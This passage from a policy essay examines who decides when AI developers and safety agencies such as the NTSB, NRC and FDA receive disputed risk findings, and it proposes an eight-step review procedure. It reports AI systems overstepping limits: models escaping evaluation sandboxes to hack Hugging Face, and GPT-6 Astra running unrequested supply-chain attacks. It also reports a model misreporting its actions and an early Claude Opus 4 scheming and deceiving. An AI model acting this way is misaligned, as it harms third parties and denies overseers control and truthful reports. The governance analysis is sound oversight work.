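OpenAI's directors also have a legal duty to consider only the company's mission in safety decisions, and not the stockholders' financial interests. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained this restriction as one of 20 concessions when they let OpenAI restructure, and Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, considers it the most important. It bars directors from overriding a finding for the stockholders' financial benefit, which is the worst reason to do so, but the mission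 is so broad that a director could sincerely believe that almost any useful release serves it.

At Anthropic, colleagues criticize the experts' draft, and then the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide. They send the report, the criticism and their decision to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust afterwards. The board and the Trust must approve the report beforehand only if Anthropic relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that much of the danger exists anyway. If Anthropic relies on this argument less, it has to explain it but doesn't need their approval.

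Anthropic's policy makes it harder to hide a finding than to override one. At least 200 employees receive the complete report, and most staff receive a lightly redacted version. Until July 2026, all staff with regular clearance received the complete report. If a report covers a model that could automate AI research and leaves out information that outside experts would need, at least one external reviewer must see the missing parts and publish an opinion. The reviewer can disagree publicly but can't block the release.

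Google DeepMind gives the least detail. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model that reaches a critical capability level needs a safety case, and external release has to wait until the "appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable. The company doesn't say who performs this function, whom they report to or who could overrule them. The whole governance section is one paragraph about clear responsibilities and escalation procedures. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter analysis, welcomes other changes in this version but calls the section thin. Google may well have a strict internal procedure, but outsiders can't check whether the company follows it because they haven't seen it.

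It also matters who can change the rules. At Anthropic, the board must approve a change after consulting the trust. At OpenAI, the advisory group reviews the change and the leadership decides, as they do for a release. OpenAI's leadership can therefore rewrite an inconvenient rule more easily than Anthropic's can, unless OpenAI's board intervenes.

### When a rival has already gone ahead

OpenAI's clause on rivals is the most precise. If another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities and weaker safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own safeguards. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. Fortune (2025) reported that safety experts were split over OpenAI's new framework. The company had previously ruled out releasing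 any model above "medium" risk.

Until February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed the company to promptly reducing the risk to an acceptable level if it couldn't introduce the required safeguards at once, whatever its competitors did. Anthropic now commits to delaying a model that could automate AI research in only two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, and its own safeguards fall short of theirs. Neither commitment applies if a single close competitor is careless, which may well be the most likely situation and is also the most dangerous. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but it doesn't promise to.

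Google DeepMind considers other companies' models when it judges the risk of misuse. It reasons that if a public model is similarly capable and has few safeguards, releasing its own model probably adds little risk. Unlike OpenAI, it doesn't commit to announcing when it has relied on this argument.

The argument that withdrawing one model hardly matters is often correct for a single company but dangerous when every company acts on it. Suppose the first model that can help design a certain weapon creates a 2% yearly chance of disaster, and each further model adds 0.2 percentage points. With six such models, the chance is 3%. A company that withdrew its model alone would lower the chance only to 2.8%, at great cost to itself. If all six withdrew, the chance would fall to zero. But each company can truthfully claim that its own model hardly matters, so none withdraws. OpenAI's promise to stay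 more protective than its rival slows the decline in safeguards, but it still lets the most careless company determine the minimum standard for everyone.

### What a score of 18% means

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much AI companies' safety frameworks commit them to. They scored 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries. The criteria covered how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks, and how they govern that process. The team published a score, the supporting quotation and its reasoning for each company on each criterion.

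The median score among the 12 companies was 18%. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 51%, so companies could close much of the shortfall with methods already in use. This is clearest in governance, where combining the best practices would score 75% but the median company scored 20%. Only Anthropic had anything like a dedicated risk executive, and seven companies scored zero on internal audit. It was often unclear who made the final decision or could veto it.

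The team assessed whether a written commitment existed, not how good it was or whether the company kept it, so a score of 18% doesn't mean that a company does 18% of what safety requires. Some criteria also needed subjective judgement. SaferAI, a non-profit, produced the study, and one of its authors also led the earlier paper that supplied the criteria. The study predates the 2026 versions of the Anthropic and Google DeepMind rules. A company could also object that rules for nuclear plants suit software badly, but the comparison between companies is harder to dismiss because they all work with the same technology.

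A company's conduct can also be better or worse than its written promises. Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that it had finished one set of evaluations three days late and had left some standard techniques out of others. It judged the risk minimal. Few people would have known if it hadn't reported this itself.

### Astra and the rule to halt

Events in the summer of 2026 tested OpenAI's rules. During safety evaluations, two of its models broke out of their isolated environment, reached the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Separately, OpenAI reported preliminary evidence in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that an upcoming model called Astra might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity.

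Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI should stop developing a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, August 2026) reported that the rewrite was still in progress. OpenAI did, however, pause part of its training for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold, as Constantin reported. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's new security controls add about 20% to the computing needed for some training.

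OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that the model met the threshold. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI required stronger safeguards and began releasing the model that week. This may not have broken the rule, because the halt applies only until the company has specified adequate safeguards. But OpenAI was writing the standard it had to meet while it had a nearly finished product waiting for release.

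In November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, also rated Critical, to a small group of vetted customers. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports OpenAI's claim that researchers had used it to find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser. Firefox's maker, Mozilla, has begun releasing fixes. This is a good argument for restricting access to a dangerous model rather than withholding it, since defenders and attackers want the same ability.

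The staff who produce the findings matter as much as the thresholds. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team in late July and divided the work among other teams. OpenAI denies disbanding the team.

### What the British government's testers found

On 28 September 2026, over three weeks after the release began, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on its own tests of Astra. It tested a pre-release version in a fully simulated environment, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers (filters that block dangerous activity) switched off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, the model completed a supply-chain attack (one that reaches its victims through software they rely on) in 29.2% of runs. Nobody had asked for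 the attack, and its targets were outside the task. GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3% of runs.

Because the filters were off, customers can't use the figure to estimate how often the product would do this. It does show that the underlying model needs the filters more than its predecessor did. The dates don't establish whether OpenAI's leadership had the result when it approved the release. AISI may have shared it privately weeks before publication, in which case OpenAI could have answered the finding publicly at launch. Otherwise, the company made its decision without important evidence from a tester that had access to the model.

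On the same day, OpenAI confirmed that it was holding back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised task and for telling users what it had done. GPT-6.1 Astra was better than earlier models at not giving up, but Jain said that a model that gives up less easily when it meets an obstacle may also be more willing to exceed its instructions.

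OpenAI withheld one model for a fault similar to the one that AISI had observed in a model already on sale. The two decisions may be consistent, because the older model's safeguards may contain the fault well enough, or the new model may have it more severely. Outsiders would need results from the same test on both models to know. Still, OpenAI gave up a product launch because of its finding, though no threshold for catastrophe required it to. But it did so under intense scrutiny, the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump.

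### Advice against an early Claude Opus 4

In 2025, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, examined an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Apollo found that the model schemed and deceived so often when deception served its goals that it advised against using the model inside or outside Anthropic. Anthropic published this advice in the report it released with the finished model that May.

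Anthropic didn't release the version that Apollo had tested. It attributed the behaviour largely to a fault that made the model too ready to follow harmful instructions, said it had corrected the fault, and released a later version. It also pointed out that Apollo's scenarios were artificial. Apollo's recommendation concerned the earlier version, so releasing the later one did not, strictly speaking, override it. Anthropic admitted the finding, acted on it and told the public. But Anthropic was mostly the judge of whether its own repair had worked, and a developer that wants to launch has an obvious interest in deciding that it has.

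### Objections inside Meta

The public learned about a dispute at Meta only because a state sued the company. In January 2026, Reuters reported on internal messages that New Mexico's attorney general had filed in court. The messages show that in early 2024 Meta's child safety staff objected to chatbot companions that could hold romantic conversations, including with minors. The state alleges that Meta, "driven by" chief executive Mark Zuckerberg, rejected its staff's recommendations. In one message, an employee wrote that the safety staff had pushed for a parental control to switch the chatbots off, and that managers had refused because Zuckerberg had decided against it.

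Meta said the state had selected messages to create a false picture. It said the documents show that Zuckerberg wanted to keep explicit chatbots away from younger users and to stop adults from creating under-age characters for romance. Shortly before the messages became public, Meta had announced that it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters until it had a new version with parental controls.

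A court filing contains one side's selection of the evidence, and Meta's reply may be right about some of it. The objections were also based on the judgement of experienced staff rather than an evaluation, but Meta could have commissioned one, for example by having testers pose as 14-year-olds and counting how often the conversation became sexual. If the state's account is accurate, the chief executive overrode his own experts on a risk to children, and no framework for catastrophic risk would have required him to explain why.

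### What the law adds

| Rule | What a company must do about a bad finding | Type of duty |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce systemic risks, and comply if the Commission orders a restriction | Act |
| EU Code of Practice | Not proceed unless the risk is acceptable by the company's own criteria, and report why | Act and explain |
| California | Publish a framework and follow it, publish risk assessments, report serious incidents | Mostly disclose |
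| New York, from January 2027 | Much the same as in California | Mostly disclose |
| White House accord | Set up internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | Voluntary |
| Embedded evaluators | Let outside evaluators work inside the company | Voluntary |

The EU's AI Act is the strongest of these laws. Developers of general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, roughly the most capable ones, must evaluate their models and reduce the risks they find. If a scientific panel of independent experts suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level, it can send the European Commission a *qualified alert* under Article 90. The alert must name the developer and give the facts and reasons behind the suspicion.

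After an alert from the panel, the Commission may demand documents and evaluate the model, either itself or through experts it appoints. If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk. It can also have the model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers began in August 2026. However, the panel can only issue alerts, and an alert does not oblige the Commission to act.

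Companies can show that they comply with the Act by signing its Code of Practice, as Stelling and colleagues explain. A signatory sets its own criteria for acceptable risk in advance and may not proceed if the model fails them. It must report to the EU's AI Office why it considered the risk acceptable, what could invalidate that judgement, and whether outside evaluators influenced the decision. This comes close to a duty to admit a finding, but the company still chooses the criteria, and all 12 companies in the SaferAI study scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, so it has to show compliance in another way.

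Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new model. They must also justify any material change to the framework and report serious incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to follow the company's own framework. The law still allows a company to release a model that its evaluators consider dangerous if the company's framework allows the release.

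Enforcing a company's own promises can also discourage it from making them. OpenAI (2026) keeps its Frontier Governance Framework separate from the Preparedness Framework, which includes practices that go beyond current law. Anthropic also handles differing legal requirements in separate documents. Separating documents this way is a sensible way to comply with many laws at once, but it could leave a company's most ambitious promises unenforceable in court. Stelling and colleagues note that what would count as a violation is still unclear.

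The New York legislature's original 2025 text of the RAISE Act would have prohibited the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The legislature and governor then agreed on a version that dropped this ban and moved the law much closer to California's. As a result, neither state's law makes clear whether a finding obliges an institution to stop.

Older laws fill part of the gap for everyday harms. New Mexico sued Meta under the state's ordinary consumer protection law, which doesn't require thousands of victims. But such cases usually start after people have been harmed, and can take years.

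### Protection for staff who speak up

Most of these duties work only if someone outside the company learns of the finding. If executives conceal it, the staff who produced it may be the only people who can reveal it. California's law protects employees who work on critical safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the statute. Large developers must also offer them an anonymous internal channel and tell them what happens to their reports. In the EU, the general whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

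Anthropic lets staff report suspected breaches of its policy anonymously, and they can choose a recipient who doesn't work under the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the report is about that officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. The company promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. OpenAI employees can raise concerns under a company policy and ask for a summary of a model's test results and the advisory group's recommendations, though OpenAI limits this for very sensitive information.

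These protections share the narrow focus of the frameworks. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The statute may not protect an employee who believes that a chatbot is harming thousands of teenagers one at a time, although general employment law may help. Employees can also report only the dangers they know about, so Anthropic's decision to let fewer people read its complete risk reports makes it less likely that someone will report a danger, even if 200 readers are still a lot.

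### An accord and a pledge

On 29 September 2026, executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee on safety. According to NDTV Profit, Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force. An auditor could still check whether a company followed its own procedure, which outsiders currently have to take on trust. But a company that followed its procedure would pass such an audit even if it released a dangerous model.

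The pledge on embedded evaluators could make more difference to individual findings. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company in September to letting outside evaluators work inside it, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. These evaluators could see a problem while the company can still fix it easily, and executives would find it harder to claim later that they hadn't known. But if the company rejects their advice, evaluators can influence the decision only when they are free to tell the board, a regulator or the public.

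### Should companies keep the last word?

The companies' best argument against an outside veto is that a release involves more than one risk, and an evaluator usually examines only one. Somebody has to weigh a model's ability to attack computers against the benefit of the 81 flaws it found in Firefox, and neither Apollo nor AISI is responsible for assessing that benefit. An outside body with a veto might also become too cautious, because the public would blame it for a disaster but rarely for blocking a useful product.

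Fixed rules have problems too, because they can become outdated. Anthropic stopped relying on prespecified tests in 2024 because its most accurate tests kept changing, and it feared that old ones would miss new dangers or raise false alarms. It has revised its definition of automated AI research twice since February 2026, the second time partly to clarify whether AI crosses the threshold if it speeds up research without accelerating overall progress. If legislators had written the first definition into law, correcting it might have taken years.

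Anthropic's argument about competition is harder to answer. If a careful company stops and the others continue, less careful developers will still build the same dangerous capability, and the careful company will lose the money and the models it needs for safety research. Critics of a slowdown apply similar reasoning to countries. CBS News reports that they fear restrictions would help China overtake the United States. It also reports that David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser, thinks the companies themselves should manage any safety risks.

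But the people who make the decision also profit from the release. They usually decide whether the evidence is strong enough, how much risk to accept and whether rivals are careless enough to justify going ahead. Every company can argue that its rivals are careless, and none can easily check whether the others are telling the truth about their safeguards. As the example of the six models showed, companies can each reason correctly and still produce a result that none of them wanted, and only somebody who can bind them all can prevent this.

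Anthropic largely accepts that reply. It writes that the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to govern all the leading developers and judge whether each one's safety argument is adequate. So at least one company defends its final say as the second-best option in the absence of such oversight.

The arguments for discretion are also stronger for withholding a model than for releasing one. A company should be free to withhold a model because its staff are uneasy, without asking anyone's permission, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. The company can act quickly and has inside knowledge, and if it is wrong, the main harm is usually a delay. When a company wants to release a model despite a credible warning of severe harm, outsiders bear much of the risk, and they have a stronger claim to have the decision made by someone who doesn't profit from the release. The EU comes closest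 to this arrangement, although the Commission has to step in against a release that the company has already approved by its own criteria.

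## Which procedures handle a disputed finding well?

A judge with no stake in the release helps only if the institution has to respond to the judge. Four American agencies have dealt with this problem for decades, each with its own rule about who must answer a warning and how. All four have failed at times, and those failures suggest most of the steps a procedure for AI would need.

| | Who gives the warning | Who decides | What the decider must do |
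|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board | Up to five outside experts | Secretary of Energy | Accept or reject in public within 45 days |
| National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) | Accident investigators | Secretary of Transportation | Answer in writing within 90 days |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) | Any member of its own staff | A senior manager, after a panel's review | Decide in writing, subject to appeal |
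| Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Committees of outside experts | FDA officials | Decide within 90 days or explain the delay |

### A nuclear board that can only advise

The US Department of Energy runs the plants that make and maintain nuclear weapons and also regulates safety at those plants. According to GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025), a review by Congress's auditors, accidents such as Three Mile Island and Chernobyl led lawmakers to doubt that the department could regulate its own plants without outside oversight. In 1988 Congress created a board that can investigate the plants but can't make rules or impose penalties, and wrote the law to make the board's advice hard to dismiss.

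Under the U.S. Code's *Board recommendations* (2023), the board sends the secretary a draft with its data and allows 30 days for comments. After the board publishes the final recommendation, the secretary has 45 days to accept or reject all or part of it, and the board can grant up to 45 more. If the secretary rejects anything, the board must reaffirm or revise its advice. The secretary then has 30 days to make a final decision, publish the reasoning and report to six congressional committees. If the danger is imminent or severe, the President decides.

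In June 2019 the board used this procedure for the plants in South Carolina that handle tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen used in nuclear weapons. It thought a violent accident could expose many workers to enough radiation to make them acutely ill or kill them. The Department of Energy rejected the recommendation. Its *Report on the Secretary of Energy's Final Decision and Supporting Reasoning* argues that the high doses came from deliberately pessimistic calculations, not forecasts, and that the department had already started or finished the improvements the board wanted. The board replied that these plans would not fully address the danger to workers. Its chairman, Hamilton (2019), voted against reaffirming the recommendation in *RFBA by Board Member Roberson to send Recommendation 2019-2 Reaffirmation Letter* because he considered it unnecessary. The department issued its final rejection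 in January 2020.

Outsiders can follow this dispute because both sides had to publish their arguments. They can see that the department gave the calculated doses less weight and considered its existing plans sufficient, and they can check whether it carried out those plans.

Savannah River Site Watch's *An Ominous Sign for Safety at DOE Sites?* (2019), a campaign group's press release, called this the first time the department had rejected one of the board's recommendations. That can be true only of complete rejections, because a notice from the Department of Energy (2011) shows that the board believed the department had rejected part of an earlier recommendation, about sampling nuclear waste. Still, if the department accepted at least part of every other recommendation for 30 years, the board has a remarkable record for a body without enforcement powers.

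Acceptance is a poor measure of safety because the Department of Energy can accept a recommendation and then do little about it. According to the department's *Report on the Secretary of Energy’s Final Decision and Reasoning* (2021), it partly accepted a 2020 recommendation on its nuclear safety rules from the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which then revised and reaffirmed the recommendation. In its *Report to Congress*, sent in January 2026, the board complained that the department still hadn't delivered what it had promised in its plan. The department can also answer a warning without acting on it. Nuclear Power Daily's *Safety panel flags seismic risks at Nevada nuclear weapons lab* (2026) describes a warning about geological faults in an underground laboratory where the department tests nuclear material with high explosives. The department replied in December 2024 that it was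 developing plans to investigate. More than a year later, the board said it had seen no substantive action.

By the summer of 2026 the department had largely stopped answering the board. In a letter to Congress that July, DNFSB (2026) listed eight requests for access that the department had explicitly refused in six months. The board couldn't review electrical testers that protect nuclear explosives from stray current. The department had also missed the deadline for a yearly tritium safety report that the board had requested because of the 2019 rejection. The board called these its worst access problems ever. The law requires the department to give the board prompt and unfettered access, but the board can't enforce that requirement and can only complain.

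The board also lacks a quorum. It needs three members and has had only one since October 2025. In November 2025 the DNFSB Office of the Inspector General (2025) noted that the Senate had received no nominations. GAO (2025) had warned that a single member could not issue recommendations or hold hearings. The board last issued a recommendation in January 2024. It is partly to blame for its weakness, because reviews in 2018 found that quarrels among its members had damaged morale and made outsiders doubt its work. But an evaluator whose seats the government can leave empty isn't fully independent of the government.

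### Ninety days to answer an accident investigator

The NTSB investigates accidents and recommends changes, but other agencies write the rules. Under the U.S. Code, the Secretary of Transportation has 90 days to say whether the department will adopt a recommendation completely, partly or not at all. The answer must include a timetable for whatever the department will adopt and detailed reasons for whatever it refuses. The NTSB publishes recommendations and answers in a free online database. The secretary must also send Congress a yearly report on recommendations about airlines, with an explanation for every missed deadline. The department's *DOT Order 2000.2* (2026) shortens the time for an answer to 30 days when the NTSB calls a recommendation urgent, and requires regular written updates on open recommendations.

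The NTSB then grades the answer. *Aviation Recommendations*, a page by PHMSA, the federal agency for pipelines and hazardous materials, lists grades that include "Open Acceptable Alternate Response" and "Open Unacceptable Response". The first allows an agency to solve the problem in its own way. The second keeps an inadequate answer on a public list, and the energy board's procedure has no equivalent.

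The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has long reported that recipients act acceptably on about four in five of its recommendations. That figure covers companies and states as well as the Department of Transportation, and the NTSB itself judges which responses are acceptable. It also tends to make recommendations after an accident, when people have died and opposition is weakest. An evaluator who warns of a harm that hasn't happened yet should expect a lower rate.

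Even when an agency's recommendations are usually answered well, some important ones go unfulfilled for years. The NTSB compared two bills in Congress and pointed out that one would not require aircraft to carry ADS-B In, which receives the positions of nearby aircraft, in any of the five kinds of airspace where the NTSB wants it. The NTSB can't stop Congress from passing the weaker bill, but legislators who vote for it can't claim that the NTSB agrees with it.

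### Dissent inside the nuclear regulator

The NRC oversees civilian nuclear power, and its engineers sometimes think it has been too lenient. Any of them can file a *differing professional opinion*. A small panel of colleagues who took no part in the disputed decision reviews it, and the employee can suggest candidates for one seat. A senior manager then decides in writing, and the employee can appeal. If managers haven't signed a document yet, staff can use a quicker process called *non-concurrence* to attach an objection and get a written reply.

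Michael Peck, a former resident inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, filed an opinion in 2013 arguing that nearby faults could shake the plant harder than its licence allowed for, and that the plant should shut down until its owner showed otherwise. The panel that reviewed it disagreed, and Peck lost his appeal in 2014. The process gave him a hearing and a reasoned answer, but the public first learned of his opinion from the Associated Press.

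Some NRC staff do not trust the process. In 2016, seven NRC engineers who were worried about a weakness in the plants' electrical supply filed a petition of the kind open to any member of the public. An internal NRC study of reprisal in 2018 described staff who believed that raising concerns had hurt their careers, and others who kept quiet because they feared it would hurt theirs. The NRC forbids retaliation, but a manager who resents a dissenter can write a slightly worse appraisal without mentioning the dissent.

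The evidence here is limited. Studies of this kind rely on what employees report, and people with a grievance may be more likely to respond. The studies show that some staff fear retaliation, but not how often retaliation happens. It is even harder to tell whether the panels reach the right answer, because the accidents they consider are so rare that neither side is likely to be proved right.

### How the FDA approved aducanumab

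The FDA asks committees of outside experts about difficult drugs. The committees hear from the company, the agency's reviewers and the public, then usually take a vote, which doesn't bind the FDA.

In November 2020 an FDA advisory committee considered aducanumab, Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease. Biogen had stopped two nearly identical trials in 2019 because an interim analysis predicted failure. In the full data, one trial suggested that a high dose slightly slowed patients' decline, while the other showed no benefit. The FDA asked the committee whether it was reasonable to treat the positive trial as the primary evidence that the drug worked. Ten members voted no, none voted yes and one was uncertain.

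The FDA approved aducanumab in June 2021 through accelerated approval, which allows the agency to rely on an effect that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. Here, the effect was the removal of amyloid plaques from the brain. But the FDA had told the committee that it wasn't using plaques in this way, so the experts had never discussed the argument on which the approval was based. Three committee members resigned in protest.

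The FDA had some grounds for its decision. Patients had no treatment for the underlying disease, some patients and families pleaded for approval, and the agency ordered Biogen to run another trial. Lecanemab, a later drug that also removes amyloid, modestly slowed decline in a large trial, which makes the FDA's theory more plausible. But about a third of patients on the high dose of aducanumab had developed swelling in the brain, usually without symptoms. Medicare restricted coverage in 2022, and Biogen abandoned the drug in 2024 without finishing the trial that should have settled whether it worked.

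FDA officials gave their reasons in writing and signed them, but that isn't enough if a decision-maker can switch to an argument that the evaluators never had a chance to examine. The FDA could have called the committee back for a day to ask about plaques.

Such departures are a minority of cases. Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019) examined 376 committee meetings with votes between 2008 and 2015 and found that the FDA disagreed with 22% of the recommendations, usually because it was stricter. Daval and colleagues (2023) studied only drugs, from 2010 to 2021, and found a different pattern. The FDA approved 97% of new drugs after a favourable vote but also about a third after an unfavourable one. Aaron Kesselheim, who had resigned over aducanumab, co-wrote the 2023 study, but others can check the counts. Neither study shows who was right when the FDA and a committee disagreed.

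### A procedure in eight steps

An institution that runs or releases an AI system could combine the best parts of these models.

| Step | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|
| 1. Fix the decision rule before anyone sees results | People choose the standard that saves their preferred option |
| 2. Give the evaluator a direct line to the decider | Managers soften the report or hold it back |
| 3. Set a deadline for challenges | Critics raise new doubts until everyone gives up |
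| 4. Have somebody else repeat the evaluation | The institution acts on a fluke or on one team's mistake |
| 5. Rule on the finding before ruling on deployment | People who dislike the consequences claim to doubt the evidence |
| 6. Require signed reasons for an override | Nobody is responsible for the harm that the institution accepts |
| 7. Notify regulators and those affected | The people at risk can't object or protect themselves |
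| 8. Set an expiry date and conditions for stopping | A temporary exception becomes permanent |

The first step, as in ordinary risk management, is to set the criteria for acceptable risk. Ziosi and colleagues describe organisations doing this at the planning stage, before they identify and analyse any risks. A good rule for AI also covers missing results. If a supplier refuses access, the system should count as untested, not as safe. This matters because, in the nuclear board's case, the department could refuse eight requests and keep running its plants as before.

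A direct line means that the evaluator's own report, not a manager's summary, goes to the people who decide. A copy should go to somebody those people don't control, such as an outside auditor. Staff who disagree with an official evaluation should be able to use the same line. Somebody outside their department should check their next appraisals, because the NRC's experience suggests that a ban on retaliation isn't enough.

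Anyone who challenges a finding has to identify a specific error and say what evidence would settle the question. "The sample is too small" is a valid challenge, and a larger sample would settle it. "The staff rely on this tool" is a reason to keep the tool, so it belongs in step 5. If no one files a challenge in time, the finding stands until new evidence appears.

A team that repeats the tests behind a disputed finding should use the same version of the system. It should fix the number of tests and the method of combining the results beforehand, because otherwise each side will want to stop when it is ahead. If a full repetition would take too long, a second team can at least rescore the original data.

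In step 5, the decision-makers record what they believe the system does, and how likely they think it is, before they decide about deployment. This keeps the finding on record, as a vote on separate premises would. If they want to rely on an argument the evaluators haven't seen, they have to send it back to them for comment. This requirement might have changed the FDA's decision on aducanumab, or at least shown what the committee thought of the plaque argument.

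An override needs the signature of one person with the power to stop the system, because members of a committee can too easily blame each other. That person should also understand the evidence. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, propose that decision-makers write a statement of their own understanding, showing that they can explain the safety argument, reason with it, predict from it, challenge it and revise it, and listing what they don't understand. Barrett and colleagues devised tests of these abilities but haven't tried them on anyone. More simply, an evaluator could question the signatory for half an hour.

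Requiring notice and an expiry date makes a decision harder to ignore afterwards. If the British police chiefs' lower match threshold had expired after six months, they would have had to defend it again, this time to a regulator who knew about it, and someone might have counted the useful leads it produced. Expiry also gives consequences to a failure to respond. When the US energy secretary doesn't answer, the plants keep running, but an AI system whose permission has expired would have to stop or go back to a safer setting.

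### The hospital tries it

Suppose the invented hospital's board had adopted this procedure before the university team began. It fixes a rule for each group, based on the nurses' old rate of 15 misses per 100 seriously ill patients:

- at 15 misses or fewer per 100, the triage tool stays as it is
- above 15 but below 20, a nurse rechecks every patient in that group whom the tool rates as able to wait
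- at 20 or more, the hospital stops using the tool for that group

The board also agrees to act on the best estimate without waiting for statistical certainty, because a missed illness would do more harm than an unnecessary recheck.

The university team sends its report directly to the board. Twenty misses in 100 records would require the hospital to stop using the tool for minority patients. Nurses spend about five hours a week rechecking these patients while challenges are open.

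The staff have 14 days to respond. Some write that they like the tool, and the board saves these comments for the deployment decision. But one nurse points out that the supplier updated the software in the spring, and that many of the misses happened before the update. The new version rates eight of the 20 missed patients correctly.

This is a good challenge, because the hospital has to decide about the version it uses now. The update may also have introduced new errors, so the team runs all 600 records through the current version instead of subtracting the eight and announcing 12 misses. The majority figure stays at 50 in 500. The minority figure falls to 15 in 100 rather than 12, because the new version misses three patients whom the old one caught.

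The staff want to stop there, because with 15 misses the tool would stay unchanged. But the board promised an independent replication, so a second team takes 300 records of seriously ill minority patients from the years before the tool was introduced and runs them through the current version.

| | Records of seriously ill minority patients | Misses | Misses per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First team, software in use at the time | 100 | 20 | 20 |
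| First team, current version | 100 | 15 | 15 |
| Second team, current version | 300 | 54 | 18 |
| Current version, both teams combined | 400 | 69 | 17 |

The board rules that the current version misses about 17 in 100, with a plausible range of 14 to 21, and withdraws the original figure for that version. Because of the challenge, the hospital keeps using the tool for minority patients instead of switching it off. But a weaker form of the finding still holds, so the hospital also keeps the recheck.

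Suppose the head of the emergency department asks for an override because she has no nurses to spare. The tool misses about 35 seriously ill minority patients a year, and if the recheck caught only a quarter of them, that would be about nine people. To grant the override, the chief executive would have to sign a statement that the hospital accepts about nine avoidable misses a year to save those five hours of nursing a week. He might have a good reason to sign, for example if the same nurses would otherwise be treating heart attacks, but he would more likely find the hours.

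The hospital informs the medical regulator and the patients' representatives, contacts the patients whom the tool misjudged, and asks the supplier to warn other hospitals. Permission to use the tool for minority patients expires after six months, by which time about 100 more of them will have arrived seriously ill. If 20 or more of those are missed despite the recheck, the hospital switches the tool off for this group without another debate. This rule would have only about a 3% chance of switching the tool off if the true miss rate were 13 in 100, and about a 90% chance if it were 25 in 100.

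### Delay that costs lives

Challenges and repeat studies take time, and patients can die while a board waits for the results. But a rule that always stops the system during a dispute can do more harm than leaving it on. Suppose the hospital switched the tool off for everyone for the eight weeks this took. At the rates first reported, that would prevent one or two misses in the minority group but cause about 14 in the majority group.

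The interim measure should depend on what the institution can undo. The hospital could limit the harm with an easy recheck, so the tool could keep running. A company whose unreleased model might help someone build a weapon should delay the release, because it can't recall the weapon. In an emergency, the institution should also be able to act first and hear challenges afterwards, much as the nuclear board can go to the President about an imminent danger.

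The older timetables are too slow for AI. The tritium dispute took nearly seven months, far longer than the gap between METR's evaluation of GPT‑5.6 Sol and the model's release. A company could allow three days for challenges if it had already hired a second team and agreed on the method. It would probably have to accept a smaller replication and, to compensate, make the first permission expire sooner.

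### Paperwork without effect

The Energy Department has had a detailed statutory procedure since 1988 and still leaves warnings unanswered. The procedure had no consequence for silence, and the government could weaken the evaluator by leaving seats empty. More forms wouldn't have fixed either problem. Expiry dates create a consequence for silence. To protect its evaluators, an institution can pay them several years in advance and let somebody else appoint them.

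The evaluator should also decide whether a promised remedy has worked, as the NTSB does when it grades responses to its recommendations. Otherwise, the people who promised the remedy can declare it a success. The procedure can't force an honest decision from leaders who will sign anything. An institution shouldn't go through all eight steps for every small complaint. It can reserve them for findings of serious harm, or of harm to people who never chose the system, and answer the rest in a paragraph.

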